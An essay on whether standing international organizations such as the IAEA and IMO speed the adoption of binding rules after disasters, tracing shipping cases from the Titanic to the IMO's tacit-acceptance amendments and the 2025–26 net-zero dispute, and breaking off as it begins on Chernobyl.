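# Standing international organizations and the making of binding rules after disasters

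## The claim, and how a standing organization could turn a disaster into law

After an accident or attack harms many people, governments sometimes adopt new international rules. Some are binding, which means that states have a legal duty to follow them. Binding rules can be in a new treaty, an amendment to an existing one or a technical annex. Other rules are soft law, meaning guidelines, declarations and action plans that governments expect one another to follow but that create no legal duty. A disaster's death toll is a poor guide to whether governments will adopt new rules and whether those rules will be binding.

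Two accidents of the 1980s show the contrast. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In the months that followed, states adopted no global treaty on chemical accidents. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The immediate death toll was far smaller, yet five months later, on 26 September, states adopted two binding conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which took effect on 27 October 1986, requires a state to report the time, location and nature of an accident whose radioactive release may reach another country and matter for safety there. The other covers assistance after such an accident.

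One explanation for the difference is that the chemical industry had no agency comparable to the IAEA. The IAEA is a standing organization, a permanent intergovernmental body with members, staff and regular meetings that existed before the disaster. Its mandate, the subjects its founding treaty allows it to act on, already included nuclear safety.

The weak form of the claim is that states agree on binding rules sooner after a disaster if an organization with the right mandate already exists. The strong form is that they rarely agree on binding rules at all without one. Neither form implies that an organization is enough by itself.

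Comparing Chernobyl with Bhopal cannot show whether a standing agency leads to binding rules, because the disasters also differed in where they did harm. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Scandinavia and Germany, while the gas at Bhopal harmed people only in India. Governments may have wanted a nuclear treaty simply because the next reactor accident could reach their own territory.

### Who makes the claim

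Ben Norman sets out a version of it in *When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?*, an essay published in about September 2025 in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination. A "warning shot" here is an event that makes a larger future risk vivid to policymakers and the public. Norman compares the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole, and COVID-19 with the epidemics before it. International agreement seems more likely, Norman concludes, under five conditions:

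- an established body has the expertise and diplomatic standing to convene states and draft a treaty quickly;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the political incentives of the main states line up;
- a workable technical or policy remedy is ready.

The organization is therefore one of five conditions. Norman warns that these conditions overlap and are a rough guide rather than a predictive model.

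The list draws on an idea from the political scientist John Kingdon. Major policy change becomes possible when an undeniable problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, which they do only briefly. This matters for the two forms of the claim because a delay can outlast the opportunity. If governments pay attention for one year and need two to build a forum, they may end up with no treaty at all.

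Norman asks whether states could have produced the Chernobyl conventions without the IAEA, and answers "Probably not, or at least much less efficiently". This contains a strong claim, that the conventions probably depended on the IAEA, and a weaker one, that the IAEA made producing them much more efficient. The argument rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives. A veto could have paralysed the UN Security Council. The General Assembly had no nuclear expertise and tended towards non-binding resolutions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly Western economies, did not include the Soviet Union. Without the IAEA, states would probably have fallen back on separate talks between Moscow and its neighbours, or on regional bodies such as the European Community.

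This is plausible, but Norman's comparisons for how long treaties take without a suitable body are weaker. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took many years, but both came out of the United Nations, which had permanent staff and meetings throughout. Difficult subject matter explains their slowness better than a missing organization does, as Norman partly concedes. In a third comparison, states concluded the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 14 months, outside the UN's standing disarmament forum. That is longer than five months, which fits the weak form, but the strong form would make a binding treaty on such a contested subject unlikely.

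Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reach a similar view from different cases. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. The researchers conclude that crisis-driven governance works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems. They argue that crises speed up the use of existing legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures, but "rarely create them from scratch". Their main example is the financial crisis, which gave more power to central banks, finance ministries and the G20, all of which already existed. Even the new Financial Stability Board succeeded an older Financial Stability Forum.

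"Governance" in the Chatham House paper covers more than binding rules. It includes Basel III, a set of international capital standards that become law for a country's banks only when that country legislates for them. The financial case therefore shows that existing institutions help states act together quickly, but not whether they help states bind themselves. On WannaCry, the paper comes closer to the strong form of the claim. It says little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. That is a causal judgement about a single event, and there are other possible explanations, including that organizations could easily have prevented the damage by installing an existing software update. The paper recommends that governments prepare treaty texts and crisis powers for AI in advance.

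### What an organization can supply

Before standing international organizations were common, states usually made treaties at one-off conferences. *The New Treaty Makers* (Alvarez, 2002) describes how this worked in the nineteenth century. Some government had to care enough about a problem to host the conference, and it then chose the guests and the agenda. Delegates often met for the first time at the conference, with whatever information their own ministries had given them. Decisions usually required unanimity. Proposals often came long after regulation was urgently needed, and states that mattered to the solution might be absent.

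An organization can remove several of these obstacles before a disaster happens. It provides a forum to which rivals already belong, as the Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA in 1986. Moscow might have stayed away if a Western government had called the conference instead of the IAEA, and Western governments might have distrusted a conference that Moscow called. The organization's staff can also help an isolated government. Alvarez notes that other states may accept a proposal that reaches them through the organization even if they would reject it from an unpopular government.

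When an organization already has a mandate, states don't have to argue over who should act, but the mandate also limits what they can agree on. During the airline hijackings of the 1960s and 1970s, the United States preferred to negotiate in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which was more efficient than the UN General Assembly. It got its conventions quickly, but it had wanted a comprehensive regime against serious terrorist violence, and an aviation body could deal only with crimes against aircraft and airports. The United States also gave up on a joint aviation boycott of states that failed to extradite hijackers, because ICAO members regarded civil aviation as a sovereign right.

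Governments also need to agree on what went wrong before they can agree on a remedy. A standing organization can offer experts whom the different sides already accept. Norman points to the IAEA's network of specialists, including the safety advisory group that analysed Chernobyl, and argues that without it, states would have had to find and vet experts during the Cold War.

Negotiators move faster if they can start from an earlier draft. Expert committees produce such texts in ordinary years: proposed conventions, voluntary guidelines that states could make binding, or studies of existing national law. An earlier treaty can also provide some of this groundwork. A framework convention, for example, sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols or annexes. Alvarez reports a common view that states would never have begun negotiating the Montreal Protocol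 of 1987, which restricts ozone-depleting chemicals, without scientific data from bodies under the preceding Vienna Convention. Framework conventions usually operate with just committees of the parties and a small staff, so there is no sharp line between a standing organization and a well-equipped treaty.

The secretariat, an organization's permanent staff, then helps write the rules by sending out questionnaires, drawing up work plans, supplying standard clauses and sometimes drafting the compromise wording. Norman argues that the IAEA secretariat was unusual in having both nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers on its staff.

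Finally, a standing organization contributes procedure. It has settled rules on credentials, proposals and voting, and some treaties add a quick way to amend technical requirements. Members have already paid for staff and meeting rooms, so a vote to "study" a possible convention looks as if it will add almost no expense. Alvarez observes that delegates usually find it easier to join a consensus for opening talks than to resist it, even when they know the process may be hard to stop.

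None of this guarantees a binding rule, and some of it can work against one. Alvarez describes organizations whose attachment to consensus produces agreements that go no further than the most reluctant states will accept, and treaties that few states ratify. Some bodies specialize in soft law. Taking a proposal to the UN Commission on International Trade Law, for instance, may mean choosing a model law or guidelines over a treaty, and some governments choose such a venue for that reason. After a disaster, an organization therefore also gives governments a convenient way to be seen acting without accepting any legal duty.

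### From proposal to entry into force

A binding rule passes through several stages, and an organization may speed up some and not others. The process at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is typical. A member state raises the need for a new convention or an amendment in one of IMO's main bodies or committees. Delegates and experts then work through drafts until the members are ready to adopt a final text by vote or consensus. According to *Conventions*, IMO's guide to its treaties, adoption completes only the first stage, and the text does not yet bind anyone.

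Each government must then consent to be bound, normally by ratifying the treaty. It may sign first, which obliges it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime and leaves time for parliamentary approval and any changes to national law. The treaty enters into force once the number of states it specifies have ratified it and any waiting period has passed. It then binds the states that have accepted it. The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions, so governments enforce them, chiefly against their own ships.

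The interval between adoption and entry into force varies widely. For the nuclear notification convention it was 31 days. Amendments to the IMO's founding treaty can take much longer, because they take effect for all members only twelve months after two thirds of them have accepted the change. According to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*, the IMO Assembly adopted an amendment giving a committee a formal place in the treaty on 7 November 1991, and it entered into force more than 17 years later, on 7 December 2008. The Assembly adopted another in November 1993, and the United Nations registered it in November 2002. These were administrative changes with little urgency, but they show how long a two-thirds requirement can delay a text that the membership has already approved.

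### Why opt-out amendments are faster

An opt-out amendment binds each party from a set date unless that party objects, and it fails altogether only if a specified number of parties object in time. The IMO calls this tacit acceptance.

Suppose, for example, that a convention on chemical storage has 90 parties, and that after an accident they adopt an amendment requiring a pressure alarm on every tank. Two governments oppose the amendment, and the other 88 have no objection, but most of those 88 have more urgent business at home.

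Under a two-thirds rule, 60 governments must send in a formal acceptance. Twenty do so in the first year, 12 in the second and 8 in the third, for a total of 40. After that, as memory of the accident fades, only 4 more do so each year, and the total does not reach 60 until the end of the eighth year.

Under an opt-out rule, the amendment takes effect 24 months after adoption unless more than a third of the 90 parties object first. Only two object, so the alarm then becomes compulsory for the other 88. The governments hold the same opinions as they did under the two-thirds rule, but silence now counts as acceptance instead of refusal.

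The IMO's experience fits the example. Its opt-out amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Under the older method, none of the amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea that members adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect.

The method works only if states have already ratified a treaty that contains the opt-out procedure, which typically covers technical annexes rather than basic obligations. An organization without such a treaty can still help states draft and adopt a text, but the text must then wait for ratifications, like one adopted at a one-off conference.

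### How to test the claim

A binding agreement that states reached without any organization counts against the strong form, and a quick one also weakens the case for the weak form. An organization that had the mandate and produced only soft law contradicts neither, though it does suggest that something else decided the outcome. The weak form is the harder one to test, since nobody can rerun 1986 without the IAEA. It depends on comparing disasters that are alike in other respects, and few are. The comparison needs the same information about each case:

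- Which standing organization existed on the day of the disaster? A body that governments founded in response does not count.
- What did its mandate cover? An agency may work in a neighbouring field and have no authority over the thing that failed.
- What draft was ready? If the text came from a national regulator or an industry group, the organization deserves less of the credit.
- Which legal route did states use: a new treaty, an opt-out amendment, an amendment that needed ratification, or soft law?
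- How many months passed from the disaster to adoption, and how many to entry into force? For the nuclear notification convention the answers are five and six.

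## Shipping: from the Titanic conference to the IMO's opt-out amendments

Governments made safety rules for ships for decades before they founded a permanent maritime organization, the IMO, and they have made them through it ever since. They later gave the IMO's main safety treaty a faster method of amendment. Shipping therefore allows a comparison over time, because the institutions changed twice while the subject and many of the governments stayed the same.

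### The Titanic and a treaty with no organization behind it

The liner *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912 after striking an iceberg, and about 1,500 people died. It had carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. No international body for shipping existed. People had suggested one before 1900, as IMO notes, but governments had not acted. The British government therefore called a conference, and delegates from 13 countries met in London from November 1913 to 20 January 1914.

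The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* describes how the delegates divided the work among six committees, whose subjects included radio, ship design, ice warnings and life-saving equipment. Lord Mersey, who headed the British delegation, had also led the British inquiry into the sinking. The delegates could therefore use a finished investigation, part of what a standing organization's experts might otherwise have supplied.

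The resulting treaty was the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. It required lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone on board, a radio on each ship, emergency drills for the crew and regular inspections. It also set up an international patrol to warn ships of icebergs.

Governments agreed on this text 21 months after the disaster. The Spectator (1914), a London magazine, called the convention memorable because governments had agreed almost unanimously, within two months, on "one of the most technical and complex subjects imaginable". The Titanic is therefore a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, at least on adoption. A host government with a large merchant fleet, a recent inquiry and a shocked public were enough to get the convention adopted.

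Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified the convention, all on 30 or 31 December 1914, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*. France, Germany, Italy, Russia and the United States signed but did not ratify. The US President had sent the treaty to the Senate on 17 March 1914, more than four months before the First World War began. When Britain ratified, it reserved the right to delay enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended.

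It is unclear whether the treaty ever took effect. The British record lists it as in force from 1 July 1915, but according to other histories the war prevented this. Either way, it did not bind most of the states that had negotiated it.

The war makes it hard to judge how much the lack of a standing organization mattered. A secretariat could not have persuaded warring countries to inspect each other's lifeboats. But with no permanent committee to resume work on the text after the war, governments had to hold another full conference. They adopted a second version of SOLAS in 1929, fifteen years after the first, and a third in 1948. By the time the IMO was established, states also had treaties on collisions, ship loading limits and oil pollution. They could evidently make binding shipping rules without a standing organization, but revising them was slower because each revision of SOLAS required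 a new conference and a new treaty.

### IMCO and the Torrey Canyon

States agreed in 1948 to found a permanent shipping agency, the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), but its founding treaty did not take effect for ten years. IMCO became the IMO in 1982. The agency's first major task was a fourth version of SOLAS, which members adopted on 17 June 1960 and which entered into force on 26 May 1965, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. The wait for ratifications, almost five years, was no shorter than before the organization existed.

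IMCO's first large test in responding to a disaster came on 18 March 1967, when the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on a reef between the Scilly Isles and Land's End. The ship was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil to Wales, and oil fouled beaches in Britain and France. *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* records that Liberia's board of investigation blamed the master's negligence alone.

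Governments already knew where to take the matter. On 28 April the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, in *Consequences of the wreck of the "Torrey Canyon"* (1967), urged member governments to jointly approach the specialized organizations, "in particular" IMCO, as early as possible. Britain secured a special session of IMCO's Council, which runs the organization between meetings of the full membership. Officials from 16 countries met in London for two days in May, and Reuters (1967) reported that they were considering drastic changes to the design and handling of tankers.

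The spill also raised legal questions that IMCO was poorly equipped to answer. One was what a coastal state could lawfully do to a foreign ship that threatened its shores from outside its territorial waters, and another was who should pay for the damage. Rares explains in *Ships that changed the law* that people harmed by an oil spill had to find a court with jurisdiction over the shipowner and a legal basis for the claim, and even then the owner could limit the amount payable.

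IMCO had no committee for such questions, so it created one. According to IMO's *Liability and compensation*, the Legal Committee began as an ad hoc group and soon became permanent, meeting twice a year. An organization with a broad enough mandate can thus acquire expertise after a disaster that it did not have before. IMCO's members did not need to amend its founding treaty, because that treaty already allowed the organization to convene conferences on international shipping. (The mandate had limits, and the IMO later declined to take up offshore drilling.)

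By November 1968 the Legal Committee had made enough progress for the IMCO Assembly, the full membership, to call a conference. The resolution, IMCO's *Convening of a Conference on "Torrey Canyon" Matters* (1968), set out how it would work:

- The conference would meet in Brussels from 10 to 28 November 1969 and deal with both the powers of coastal states and compensation.
- The Secretary-General would send governments two sets of draft articles beforehand and ask for comments.
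- The drafts and the comments together would form the basic working documents.

No international staff had done comparable preparation for the Titanic conference. The later conference, however, drew on both IMCO's draft and one on liability by the Comité Maritime International, a private association of maritime lawyers, so IMCO deserves only part of the credit for the wording.

The conference adopted two conventions. One allows a coastal state to take measures on the high seas against a foreign ship after an accident that creates a grave risk of oil pollution. The other, the Civil Liability Convention, makes the shipowner liable for pollution damage.

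Adoption came 32 months after the spill, 11 months slower than after the Titanic. This counts somewhat against the weak form of the claim, though the two tasks differed. The 1914 conference mostly set standards for equipment and operations, for which national rules offered a model. The 1969 conference had to reconcile different legal systems and decide how much a shipowner should pay. The Civil Liability Convention did not have the ratifications it needed until 1975, as Marine Technology News notes, eight years after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground. IMCO had given states a forum, staff and drafts, but it could not make their parliaments ratify the convention.

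### The amendments that never took effect

Amending existing treaties was also a problem. IMCO's members had intended to keep the 1960 version of SOLAS current through regular amendments, and they adopted six sets, in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. None received the required acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

The rule also became harder to satisfy as more states joined a treaty. IMO points out that amending a convention usually took more acceptances than bringing it into force. If 15 ratifications brought a treaty into force and 75 more states then joined, an amendment would need 60 acceptances, four times as many as the treaty itself had needed.

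In these years IMCO met nearly all the conditions in the explanation. It had a clear mandate over ship safety, expert committees, a secretariat and finished texts that its members had approved. But it lacked a workable procedure for turning approved texts into law, so a series of them had no legal force and did little to protect ships' passengers.

### The 1974 remedy

In 1974 the members replaced the whole treaty. The new version included the stranded amendments and, in Article VIII, the opt-out method of tacit acceptance. *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the article, which works as follows for the technical rules in the treaty's annex:

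1. A government sends a proposed amendment to the Secretary-General, who circulates it to all IMO members and all parties to SOLAS at least six months before discussion.
2. The Maritime Safety Committee votes. Every party may take part, even if it does not belong to the IMO. At least a third of the parties must be present, and two thirds of those present and voting must be in favour.
3. The Secretary-General sends the adopted text to all parties. It counts as accepted after two years, unless the committee has chosen a different period by a two-thirds vote. That period cannot be shorter than one year.
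4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object within the period. It also fails if the objecting parties together hold at least half of the world's merchant fleet by gross tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

The default is therefore 30 months from the notice to entry into force, and the minimum is 18.

SOLAS now has 168 parties, according to The National Archives. Under a two-thirds rule, an amendment would need 112 formal acceptances, whereas under Article VIII, opponents need 57 objections to stop it by number alone. In principle, 38 votes could adopt an amendment if only 56 parties attended and all of them voted.

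The tonnage test protects states with large fleets, since a rule would be of little use if half the world's shipping did not follow it. It also lets a few governments with very large ship registers block an amendment that almost everyone else supports.

A government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, but its ships may face trouble in foreign ports. Ships carry certificates to show that they meet the rules, and ports in other countries normally accept them. If a government has objected, other parties need not recognize its ships' certificates on the matters that the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the committee allows it, and other parties must still honour its ships' certificates.

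The opt-out procedure does not cover changes to the treaty's articles or to the annex's first chapter, on surveys and certificates, which still need acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Amendments concerning a ship's structure apply only to new ships unless the amendment expressly provides otherwise. ICAO likewise keeps aviation's technical standards in annexes, separate from the main treaty.

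Members adopted the new SOLAS on 1 November 1974, and according to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, it entered into force on 25 May 1980. That took more than five years, but the new convention was meant to avoid slow ratification of later amendments.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow door open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes and 193 people died.

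The ship was a roll-on/roll-off ferry, on which vehicles drive aboard at one end and leave at the other. This design needs a long open deck without the dividing walls that slow flooding on other ships. IMO members had known about the danger for years. According to an IMO paper on ferry safety (IMO, 1997), France proposed stricter rules for roll-on/roll-off cargo ships in 1976. Some delegations replied that these ships did not need special regulations, and the committee sent the French report to its sub-committees for study. In 1983 Norway submitted a study of 341 accidents, in which 60 per cent of the ships reported to have capsized or sunk after a collision had done so in less than ten minutes.

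Before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, the IMO had the mandate, the evidence and, since 1980, the fast amendment procedure, but it still had no rule requiring an indicator on the bridge to show that a door was open. Governments had a standing organization but did not act on the warnings until after the disaster, when photographs of the capsized ship appeared in newspapers and on television.

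Britain brought proposals to the IMO soon afterwards, many of them based on its inquiry. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the first package in April 1988, 13 months after the disaster. It required door indicators on the bridge, a way to detect leaks through the doors, surveillance of the vehicle deck and better emergency lighting. The committee also used its power to shorten the waiting period, so the rules took effect on 22 October 1989, 18 months after adoption. IMO records that this was the first time the procedure had brought an amendment into force in under two years. The shorter period, first used as an emergency measure, is now close to the usual one.

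A second package followed in October 1988, at a special session that Britain requested and paid for. It required crews to lock cargo doors before departure and keep them closed until the next berth. New passenger ships also had to meet a stricter standard, which became known as SOLAS 90, for staying upright after damage. These rules took effect on 29 April 1990, again after 18 months.

Much of the speed came from work that others had already done. Members had begun drafting the stability standard years earlier, after the ferry *European Gateway* capsized in 1982, killing five people. The *Herald* disaster moved that draft up the agenda. Britain pressed for the remaining proposals and supplied the analysis and some of the money. The IMO contributed a committee that could turn British proposals into law for more than a hundred countries without waiting for each to ratify.

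The new stability standard covered only new ships, and Britain wanted to extend it to existing ferries between 1994 and 2004. The shipping industry cited British estimates that upgrades would cost an average of £650,000 per ship. In April 1992 every government except Britain and Ireland preferred a weaker version, phased in over 11 years from 1 October 1994. So in 1993 Britain reached a separate agreement that applied the full standard on most ferry routes between its ports and continental Europe.

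### The Estonia and the Stockholm Agreement

On 28 September 1994, three days before the first existing ferries had to comply with the weaker standard, the *Estonia* sank in a storm in the Baltic Sea. Waves had torn off its outer bow door, and water had flooded the car deck. The disaster killed 852 people.

This time the first proposal came from the organization's own Secretary-General, William O'Neil, who called on 4 October 1994 for a complete review of ferry safety by a panel of experts. The Maritime Safety Committee set up the panel in December and considered its report the following May. Members then circulated draft amendments, which had to go out six months before a vote, and adopted them at a special conference in November 1995, 14 months after the disaster. The amendments took effect on 1 July 1997, 19 months after their adoption.

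The panel was quick partly because it left out the cost-benefit analysis that would normally accompany binding amendments, which it had too little time to do. Its instructions were to consider unlikely accidents with unacceptable consequences. Governments and industry lent the experts to the IMO free of charge.

At the conference, members unanimously agreed to apply the full SOLAS 90 standard to existing ferries, with deadlines from 1998 to 2005. This was close to what Britain had sought in 1992. Members also required a record of everyone on board, better escape routes and fast rescue boats.

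They could not agree on the panel's most demanding proposal, that a ferry should remain stable with up to 50 centimetres of water on its vehicle deck. Britain estimated that bringing its fleet up to SOLAS 90 would cost about £23.6 million, and that the water-on-deck standard would add another £28.6 million. Several countries feared having to scrap ships. Others said seas in their regions were calm enough to make the standard unnecessary.

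Supporters of the proposal gave up on making it a worldwide rule, and the conference instead passed a resolution allowing two or more governments to set the stricter standard for every ferry on scheduled routes between their ports. The governments that most wanted this standard then concluded the Stockholm Agreement, which took effect on 1 April 1997, three months before the global amendments. They acted regionally because northern European waters are rough, because their publics had just seen the *Estonia* sink, and because they lacked the support for a worldwide rule.

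The episode shows that opt-out amendment can bring an agreed text into force quickly but does not make reluctant governments agree to a strict one. The IMO did make the regional solution easier by settling in advance who could join such an agreement, what it could require and how other states would take part in the talks.

| Disaster | Binding rule | Months from disaster to adoption | Months from adoption to entry into force |
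|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, April 1912 | First SOLAS convention | 21 | 17 by the British record; disputed |
| *Torrey Canyon*, March 1967 | Civil Liability Convention | 32 | 67 |
| *Herald of Free Enterprise*, March 1987 | SOLAS amendments, April 1988 | 13 | 18 |
| *Herald of Free Enterprise*, March 1987 | SOLAS amendments, October 1988 | 19 | 18 |
| *Estonia*, September 1994 | SOLAS amendments, November 1995 | 14 | 19 |

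Rules were adopted faster after the ferry disasters than in either earlier case, except that the second *Herald* package took nearly as long as the *Titanic* convention. This comparison does not isolate the organization's effect, because amending an existing treaty is easier than writing a new one, and both ferry disasters struck wealthy European countries with experience of getting proposals through the IMO.

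A better comparison is between the IMO before and after the new procedure. Between 1966 and 1973 it adopted six sets of SOLAS amendments, and none took effect. After 1980 its ferry amendments did become binding. The packages in the table took effect within 19 months of adoption, and the 1992 rules for existing ferries took about 30 months. The ferry disasters attracted more public attention than most earlier amendments had, but that is unlikely to explain why all the ferry amendments took effect when none of the earlier six sets did. In shipping, the method of amendment seems to have mattered at least as much as the existence of the organization.

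### The net-zero rules and the fight over tacit acceptance

In a current dispute, powerful members oppose a proposed rule. The dispute shows how far a mandate, a secretariat, a finished draft and an opt-out procedure can take a proposal without broad agreement. No single disaster prompted the dispute, so it does not test how an organization responds to one.

Shipping produces about 3 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 IMO members set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved draft rules to pursue it. These rules, called the Net-Zero Framework, would limit the emissions intensity of ship fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limit. They would form a new chapter in an annex to MARPOL, the IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships, which has its own opt-out procedure. The members planned to adopt the rules in October 2025 and bring them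 into force in 2027.

Support for the framework was weaker than its approval in April suggested. The United States had not attended the April meeting, and many states had abstained, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, an association of shipowners. BIMCO also describes a US campaign against the framework that intensified over the summer. When the Marine Environment Protection Committee met in London from 14 to 17 October to adopt the rules, objections were stronger than before.

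Opponents also objected to the procedure. They proposed that the committee adopt the framework by explicit acceptance, which would require each government's formal consent, and many delegations supported them. The draft contained fixed dates that depended on tacit acceptance, under which the rules could take effect 16 months after adoption. With explicit acceptance, nobody could say when or whether the rules would take effect, and some of the dates might have passed before they became binding. The SOLAS amendments of 1966 to 1973 had failed under the same procedure.

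The committee never voted on that question. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*. Some earlier supporters had changed position. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework*, by the engine makers' association CIMAC, reports that China and India voted to postpone, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained. The United States called the result a "win", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

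The opponents needed only enough votes to stop the committee from adopting any amendment, not the objections required to block one after adoption. Silence counts as consent only after the committee adopts an amendment, so a government that wants a rule must first win a vote.

The disagreement was partly about the IMO's mandate. BIMCO reports that several governments thought a fund collecting large sums from shipowners went beyond the purpose of MARPOL. The IMO's lawyers had advised that the treaty could accommodate the fund if its parties decided it should. Governments had agreed to use tacit acceptance for changes to equipment and operating rules, but some now resisted using it for what looked to them like a tax.

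The opt-out procedure still works for less divisive matters. Amendments to SOLAS and MARPOL on reporting containers lost at sea entered into force on 1 January 2026, ten weeks after the adjournment (IMO, *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*). BIMCO thought it important that the October meeting had ended without choosing explicit acceptance, which would have broken with some 50 years of practice.

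The extra year did not produce an agreement. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), a working group met before the next committee session but did not agree on a text, and several delegations argued that mandatory payments did not belong in the MARPOL annex. When the committee met from 30 November to 4 December 2026, it did not reopen the adjourned session or vote on the framework.

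Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most governments, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states, still supported the framework. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers remained opposed. Members instead approved the outline of a weaker compromise. It replaces the framework's two-level emissions targets, at least at first, with a single target whose size members have yet to decide. It also lets shipping companies meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund.

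The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports the argument that a divided vote could make later work on guidelines and certification harder. This concern is reasonable because the IMO depends on governments to enforce its rules, but avoiding divided votes also gives determined opponents a good reason to hold out.

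Negotiators will take up a new legal text in April 2027. The rules would now enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Tonga has warned that the compromise only postpones the main disputes, and Tuvalu's foreign minister has said that island states may take the matter elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice.

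## Nuclear power: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The IAEA existed before the three best-known accidents at nuclear power stations, Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Its members adopted two treaties five months after Chernobyl. They produced guidelines after Three Mile Island, and an action plan and a declaration after Fukushima, none of them binding. Because the IAEA existed in all three cases, its existence cannot explain why the outcomes differed, but it may explain why states could act so quickly in 1986.

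### An agency with standards but little authority

States founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to make sure that the agency's assistance did not serve military purposes. Its founding treaty, the Statute, also allows it to set safety standards, but these are binding only for activities that the agency assists. For all other reactors they are recommendations, which a government may write into national law or ignore.

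The International Atomic Energy Agency made little use of the authority it had over nuclear safety. Monica Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* reports that the agency never carried out a safety inspection without an invitation. In 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" in its safety rules with "safety missions". It was much more active on safeguards, the checks that stop states from diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most states had accepted those checks in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no comparable treaty covered reactor safety. Clayton's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (1987) reports that the agency's proposed budget for 1986 set aside $33.6 million for safeguards and $16.7 million for nuclear energy and safety combined.

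By then states had long had binding rules on safety at sea and in the air. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a joint report with the IAEA, explains that nuclear power was different because ships and aircraft travel between countries, while a power station stays in one place under one government. Governments could treat a station's safety as their own affair until an accident showed otherwise.

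### Three Mile Island: a proposed treaty becomes guidelines

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its containment building held most of the radioactive material, and the accident did no significant harm outside the United States, but it alarmed governments elsewhere. West Germany, Brazil and Sweden wrote to the IAEA asking it to give safety more attention. In June its Board of Governors, which takes most decisions between the annual meetings of the full membership, added the exchange of safety information and mutual help in emergencies to the agency's programme.

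The agency then built up voluntary services. From 1982 it offered Operational Safety Review Teams, groups of ten to twelve experts who visit a power station at the host government's request. They study documents, watch the staff at work and compare what they see with international guidelines. Their report goes to the government, which decides whether to act on it. The agency ran 13 such missions between 1983 and 1986. In 1983 it began collecting national reports of malfunctions so that operators could learn from one another.

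The United States, where the Three Mile Island accident had occurred, joined the Netherlands and Sweden in asking the IAEA to convene government representatives to draft a binding convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency assistance. Earlier attempts had failed. In the 1960s the IAEA had worked on a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance, but its members came to regard it as unattainable. The agency instead circulated model agreements that neighbouring states could use if they wished.

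Members again chose to write advisory texts before attempting a treaty. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, they accepted that a binding agreement would be useful but expected it to take a long time, and the advisory texts could later serve as a starting point for one. The foreword to IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) says that one expert group made recommendations in June 1982, the Board in September authorized the Director General to carry them out, and another group prepared guidelines on assistance in April 1983. The agency published these in January 1984 and the guidelines on notification a year later.

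The first of the two sets appeared almost five years after the accident. The IAEA had a mandate, a secretariat, experts and a proposal from three governments, including the world's largest producer of nuclear power, but too few of its members were willing to be bound. The US government judged that states were not ready to accept legal obligations on these subjects.

### Chernobyl: the agency in the first days

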